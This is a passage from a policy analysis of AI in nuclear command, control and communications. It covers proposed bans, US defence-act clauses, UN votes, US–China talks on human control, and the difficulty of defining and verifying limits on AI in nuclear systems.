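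Scharre and Depp are more positive about human-control pledges. They had argued for one between the US and China, and in June 2026 they called the resulting pledge a "valuable first step", with much work still to do. However, the AI Frontiers article *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that no government is likely to hand launch decisions to machines, now or later, and argues that the real danger is arms racing and human miscalculation. If that is right, the pledge mostly forbids something governments did not want to do anyway.

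Human control may also weaken with time. Participants in the federation's workshop worried that people who rely on AI would lose the skills they need to check it. An officer who had assessed raw radar tracks for ten years could challenge a bad score from the AI, but a successor who had only read the scores might not know how.

None of this makes a case for the committee's prohibition. Much of the AI that worries Shanahan lies outside NC3, so a ban limited to NC3 would not cover an intelligence summary that a language model drafted in another agency. He does not want to halt AI adoption, and he expects AI to be valuable in work such as weapon safety. But he thinks careful study might justify prohibiting some uses outright.

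Johnson made the most practical request when the committee asked him for one recommendation. He wanted guidance on developing AI for NC3, including how ministers would reconcile this work with what he called their "AI-free nuclear pledge". That phrase overstated the pledge, which has never ruled out AI in nuclear systems. But his question was a good one, because somebody has to decide which uses of AI are compatible with political control. In its reply, the Government announced general rules for dependable military AI but offered no guidance specific to nuclear command.

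### Rules between the two

A government could forbid AI to do certain jobs and allow it to do others, and Kimball proposes several such rules. Nuclear states would build "firebreaks" into their command systems to automatically block any step towards nuclear use that a human had not approved. AI that helps with early warning would have no physical connection to launch systems. Military planners would not use AI to choose targets for nuclear war plans or to devise new strike options during a conflict. States would also give a standing group of experts regular reports on the AI they use.

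The physical separation is probably the easiest of these rules to justify, because it costs little and protects against both software faults and bad decisions. But it wouldn't stop a leader who believes a false warning from personally giving the order.

A rule requiring independent warning channels would address that problem. Officials would need confirmation from two channels that shared no AI model, training data or data-cleaning software before they told a leader that an attack was under way. As calculated earlier, a second alarm is strong evidence only if it is independent of the first. A stricter version would keep machine learning out of one channel but still let the state use AI to filter out false tracks in the other. If one channel failed, however, a real attack might go unconfirmed for longer. That delay would be hard to accept for a country that relies on firing before missiles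 land, but easier for Britain.

Shanahan suggests requiring analysts to declare any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A leader who knew that a model had written part of a briefing could then ask for the underlying reports. Disclosure would take little effort, but in a 15-minute crisis there might be no time to read the reports.

The federation also recommended that officials compare AI with simpler alternatives before installing it. Its participants observed that a government has several ways to give its leader more time to decide, some of them less risky than AI. Britain already gives its leader more time by relying on submarines.

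Officials do not yet have a settled set of such rules to choose from. The European Leadership Network aims to produce one through its *Firebreaks* project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. The partners plan to test their proposals for the US first, in tabletop exercises, and then ask specialists whether the proposals would suit other nuclear states.

### How Congress has drafted the rule

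The principle tends to become narrower when American legislators turn it into statutory language. Johnson discussed one such bill with the committee, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which three Democrats and a Republican sponsored in 2023. Its funding ban would have written into law what was then only a policy in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

Johnson reported that opponents said the bill would weaken deterrence by frustrating efforts to process data faster, and would leave a president less time to respond. Both are odd objections to a bill on launch authority, since the military could still use AI to process warnings. They would be much stronger against the Lords' prohibition, which would stop that use.

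The sponsors wanted Russia and China to make similar commitments, but the critics' remaining objection was that those countries would have less reason to negotiate if the US gave up automated launch in advance. Johnson found this persuasive. The objection looks weaker now, because China publicly agreed to the principle of human control in November 2024, after the US had already adopted it. It also matters less for the committee's proposal, under which states would give up AI together.

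Congress has enacted a weaker measure. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 is headed "Sense of Congress", according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* entry, and such provisions normally express an opinion without creating an enforceable duty. The text, quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, states that AI should not compromise safeguards including positive human action on a president's orders, the functioning of weapons and "the validation of communications from command authorities".

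The clause on communications is useful because it addresses bad authentication, which can defeat human control. The section is weaker on attack scoring, because it protects the carrying out of a decision but not the information behind it. Encode, the advocacy group that helped to draft the section, confirms this reading in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, which describes the policy as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications.

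The next year's act added general oversight of military AI, with a gap that could matter for nuclear command. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that the Pentagon must assess its "major" AI systems by January 2028, but that only systems with at least 500 users a year count as major. They point out that some of the most consequential systems may have very few users. A warning tool used by a few dozen operators in a command centre, for example, could be left out of the assessment.

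A firmer rule appeared in June 2026 in the US Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027. The draft would categorically prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It leaves out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill eight days before the committee finished the draft.

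By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the act, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). If the Senate's nuclear clause became law, it would be more binding than the British promise but would cover hardly anything more. Officials could still give a president a list of targets that software had chosen.

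## Whether nuclear-armed states could agree on limits and check them

In June 2023, six months before publishing its report, the committee asked King and Johnson whether international rules on AI in nuclear command were realistic. King, the UN disarmament official, said that legally binding agreements were increasingly hard to achieve, and that people had good reason to doubt whether one on AI in NC3 could be verified or enforced. He still wanted nuclear-armed states to try to reach an agreement. He said that one short of a treaty would have real value if all of them joined, especially if it also prohibited interference with NC3. The UK Parliament transcript quotes him as calling such an agreement "not politically binding", but he had just been discussing legally binding ones, so he probably meant "not legally".

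King suggested starting with the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states, known as the P5: the US, Russia, China, France and the UK. They could make a commitment at the treaty's 2026 review conference without amending the treaty, though King was not "overly optimistic" that they would.

Johnson thought it "slightly unrealistic" to bring AI into the NPT. Inspectors can monitor the uranium and plutonium that nuclear weapons need, because these are physical materials, but AI is mostly software. A weapon that uses AI may look exactly like one that doesn't, and "tweaking" the software is often enough to turn one into the other.

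Both witnesses favoured narrower rules than the committee eventually did, and neither asked for AI to be removed from nuclear command altogether. King's one recommendation to Britain was to work with other nuclear states on practical ways to reduce risk, including human control over launches. Johnson's suggestions included bans on autonomous launch and on attacking NC3.

### What governments have put in writing

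Governments have produced several texts that bear on the question. None is legally binding.

| Text | Who supported it | What humans must control | Does it address AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, 2022 | France, UK, US | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | No |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | The US and dozens of other states | Nothing specific to nuclear weapons | Yes |
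| Seoul *Blueprint for Action*, 2024 | About 60 states, including the UK and US but not China | The same actions as in the 2022 paper | Yes |
| Biden–Xi understanding, November 2024 | China, US | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | 118 states, none of the P5 among them | NC3 systems, including those that use AI | Yes |

The US originally wanted a nuclear clause in the Political Declaration. Shanahan notes in his article for the Arms Control Association that the draft repeated the 2022 promise almost word for word, but that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. The clause reappeared a year later in the *Blueprint for Action* from a conference on military AI in Seoul.

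The understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi matters most politically, because it is the only one of these texts that China has supported. It is also the narrowest of those that deal with nuclear weapons. It requires a human to make the decision to use them but sets no limits on AI before that decision. Perry World House (2026), a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in November 2026 that governments had not yet formally committed to renouncing even machine launch, which they had found relatively easy to disavow.

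In 2023 the European Leadership Network brought together experts from all five NPT nuclear states. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini 2023) reported from this project that all five stressed human oversight of nuclear decisions, but that it was unclear how far they meant the same thing by it. In 2025 the General Assembly listed public affirmations of human control by China, the US, France and the UK, but none by Russia.

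### The vote at the United Nations

Mexico led the drafting of the first General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command. The 16 October draft, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (United Nations, 2025), lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other original sponsors.

The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), "demands" human control and oversight of NC3, although the Assembly can only make recommendations. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies saying that AI in NC3 "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell other governments, where security allows, how they carry them out. The resolution covers more than the launch decision, but it is much weaker than the Lords' proposal because it allows for AI in NC3.

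Britain still voted against the resolution, which the Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations listed the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the UK and the US, so six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted no. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the text or abstained, so China, which is not among the listed opponents, must have abstained.

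After an earlier committee vote, France delivered an *Explanation of vote* (2025) for itself, Britain and the US. The three states objected that the text did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, then restated their 2022 promise.

This is a weak reason for opposing a text whose main demand Britain says it already meets. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records that Switzerland also wanted more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, but voted in favour. Japan wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, and abstained. The three allies may have objected more to the request to publish policies and report on them than to the missing paragraph on benefits, though they did not say so.

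Mexico had already softened the draft to gain the support of nuclear-weapon states. Egypt regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that these states "still elected to turn their back". The UK Government would not vote for a resolution on human control, two years after the Lords committee asked it to campaign for a prohibition.

The US has also become more hostile to international rules on military AI in general. In 2024 it supported a broader resolution on the subject, but in 2025 both it and Russia voted against a similar one. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's warning about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology.

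### The meetings of 2026

The NPT review conference ended in May without consensus, even though its chair had cut the draft outcome document down to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House. It was the third review conference in a row to fail, and its failure closed off the route King had suggested. Even a successful conference would not have met his condition that every nuclear-armed state take part, because India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the NPT and North Korea says it has left.

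The US and China made more progress, though little of it is in writing. Axios reported in September 2026 that the US had announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

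The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The reported remarks were about AI or military decisions in general, so they add little to the 2024 understanding on nuclear use.

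Non-nuclear states have continued to press for limits. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, and warned about AI in nuclear command. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

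None of these texts or talks produced an agreement like the one the Lords proposed. Even the governments that accept the human-control principle have done little to follow it up. Kimball wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, September 2026) that nuclear-weapon states had not held sustained discussions on how each would apply and enforce the principle.

### Why a complete ban is hard to define

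A treaty does not always need to define the weapons it covers. King told the committee that the NPT never defines a nuclear weapon and that this has not hurt its enforcement. The later prohibition treaty leaves the term undefined for the same reason. He said governments were converging on a description of autonomous weapons based on what a system does and how far humans control it, whatever technology it uses.

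The NPT is not a very good model for limits on AI because people broadly agree on what a nuclear weapon is, while specialists still disagree about whether AI includes older rule-based software.

Describing functions instead of technology would help with new kinds of AI, but it could also prohibit the old programs. For example, a rule that no software in NC3 may estimate whether a missile launch is real would need no definition of AI, but it would apply to both. To exempt the old programs, the drafters would have to distinguish machine learning from hand-written rules, and then decide how to treat programs that combine the two. Alternatively, they could specify what a human must do, but that would again be a promise of human control.

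### What an inspector could see

If two rivals agreed to remove machine learning from NC3 and let each other's inspectors in, the inspectors would have to show that no system still used it. In the US, they would have to examine more than 200 separate systems, and engineers could install a new program the day after the inspectors left.

Cryptography could help a little. Inspectors could calculate a "hash" of an approved program, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program. On a later visit, they could recalculate it and compare the two. A match would show that this copy of the program was unchanged, but not that the military was using it or that no other computer was feeding it AI-generated data. Operators also have to update software to fix security flaws, so the hash would often change for innocent reasons.

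Inspection could also do harm, because an inspector who can read early warning software may learn how to fool it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare partly because a state that reveals enough to prove it is complying may also reveal enough to make itself vulnerable. NC3 is close to the worst case of this trade-off. The British Government will not discuss the details of its system even with the House of Lords, so it seems very unlikely to show the code to Russia.

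A ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons would be easier to verify than a broader ban, but would cover less of the danger. An inspector could confirm, for example, that two people have to turn keys to complete a circuit that no computer can close. The inspector might not need access to the warning software. They could still miss a hidden bypass, but would at least be looking for something physical.

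The entanglement of nuclear and conventional systems makes the problem worse, and that entanglement may grow. According to Kimball, the head of American nuclear forces said in October 2024 that AI offered potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". A state could honestly say it had bought an AI tool for conventional war and still use the tool's output in a nuclear crisis.

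Perry World House argues that people often overstate the obstacles to agreements on AI. In its view, how fast AI advances matters less than how fast armed forces can adopt it, and adoption is slow enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years. It also points out that much AI comes from private companies whose testing practices are partly public, so an agreement could refer to those practices without exposing secret programs. These are good arguments for starting talks now, but they don't show how an inspector could establish what software a rival is running.

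The political conditions are poor too. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The treaty allowed inspectors to count warheads on missiles, which is much easier than auditing code, but the two countries had stopped even those inspections years before it expired.

### Smaller steps

Saltini made the proposal closest to the committee's in November 2023, before the committee published its report. She called for nuclear-weapon states to agree quickly to a moratorium on high-risk AI models in NC3. A scoring system would determine which models counted as high-risk, and large language models would be an obvious candidate. For less risky models, she proposed talks between governments on keeping human control. A moratorium would not cover older software and would avoid much of the problem of definition, but it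 would be just as hard to verify as a ban on machine learning.

Most of the proposals from 2025 and 2026 are more modest. Kimball wants the major nuclear-armed states to commit formally to human control, either in a binding agreement or by coordinated action, which could mean each issuing its own declaration. Outsiders could check that a declaration exists and whether published doctrine, budgets or official testimony contradict it, but they could not check the software.

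Nuclear-armed states have made promises before that nobody could verify. In 1994 the US and Russia announced that they would stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other, and Britain made a similar arrangement with Russia, but crews could restore the targets within minutes. A promise not to automate launch would be harder to break quickly, since a state would need time to build and test an automated system, and someone might reveal the work. But the Soviet Union's semi-automatic Perimeter system had been in service for years before Western analysts described it publicly.

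Kimball also proposes technical talks on the "firebreaks" he wants in command systems. Officials could explain where a human has to approve an action and how they test that requirement, without handing over code. They might also compare how they test for false alarms. Such talks would show whether a rival had thought seriously about the problem, even if its answers were vague, but not whether it had installed the safeguards it described. States would be reluctant to disclose error rates because these could help an attacker.

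An incident channel deals with one event at a time. The US and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately if unidentified objects detected by their warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar agreement for AI could cover a corrupted model or a sudden burst of false tracks. A call might explain why a country's radars had gone offline or its forces had moved, but it could not settle whether an attack was under way, because an attacker would also say it was a mistake. The channel would be most useful if officials had practised using it for harmless faults, so that each side had some record of the other telling the truth.

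King and Johnson wanted states to promise not to attack one another's NC3, which would address a danger that the Lords' ban does not cover. The victim of a cyberattack may detect it, so checking compliance would not depend entirely on access to a rival's systems. But it can be hard to prove who was responsible, and an intruder who is only spying may look much like one preparing sabotage.

States would also need to know which systems were off limits. A partial model is the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations, under which they exchange lists of sites every January. A list of NC3 networks would be far more sensitive, because an enemy could use it to choose targets if the agreement broke down. A general promise without a list would be safer to make, but could lead to disputes about shared satellites and data links. Johnson thought governments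 could begin by stigmatising cyberattacks on NC3, without waiting for the political conditions a treaty would need.
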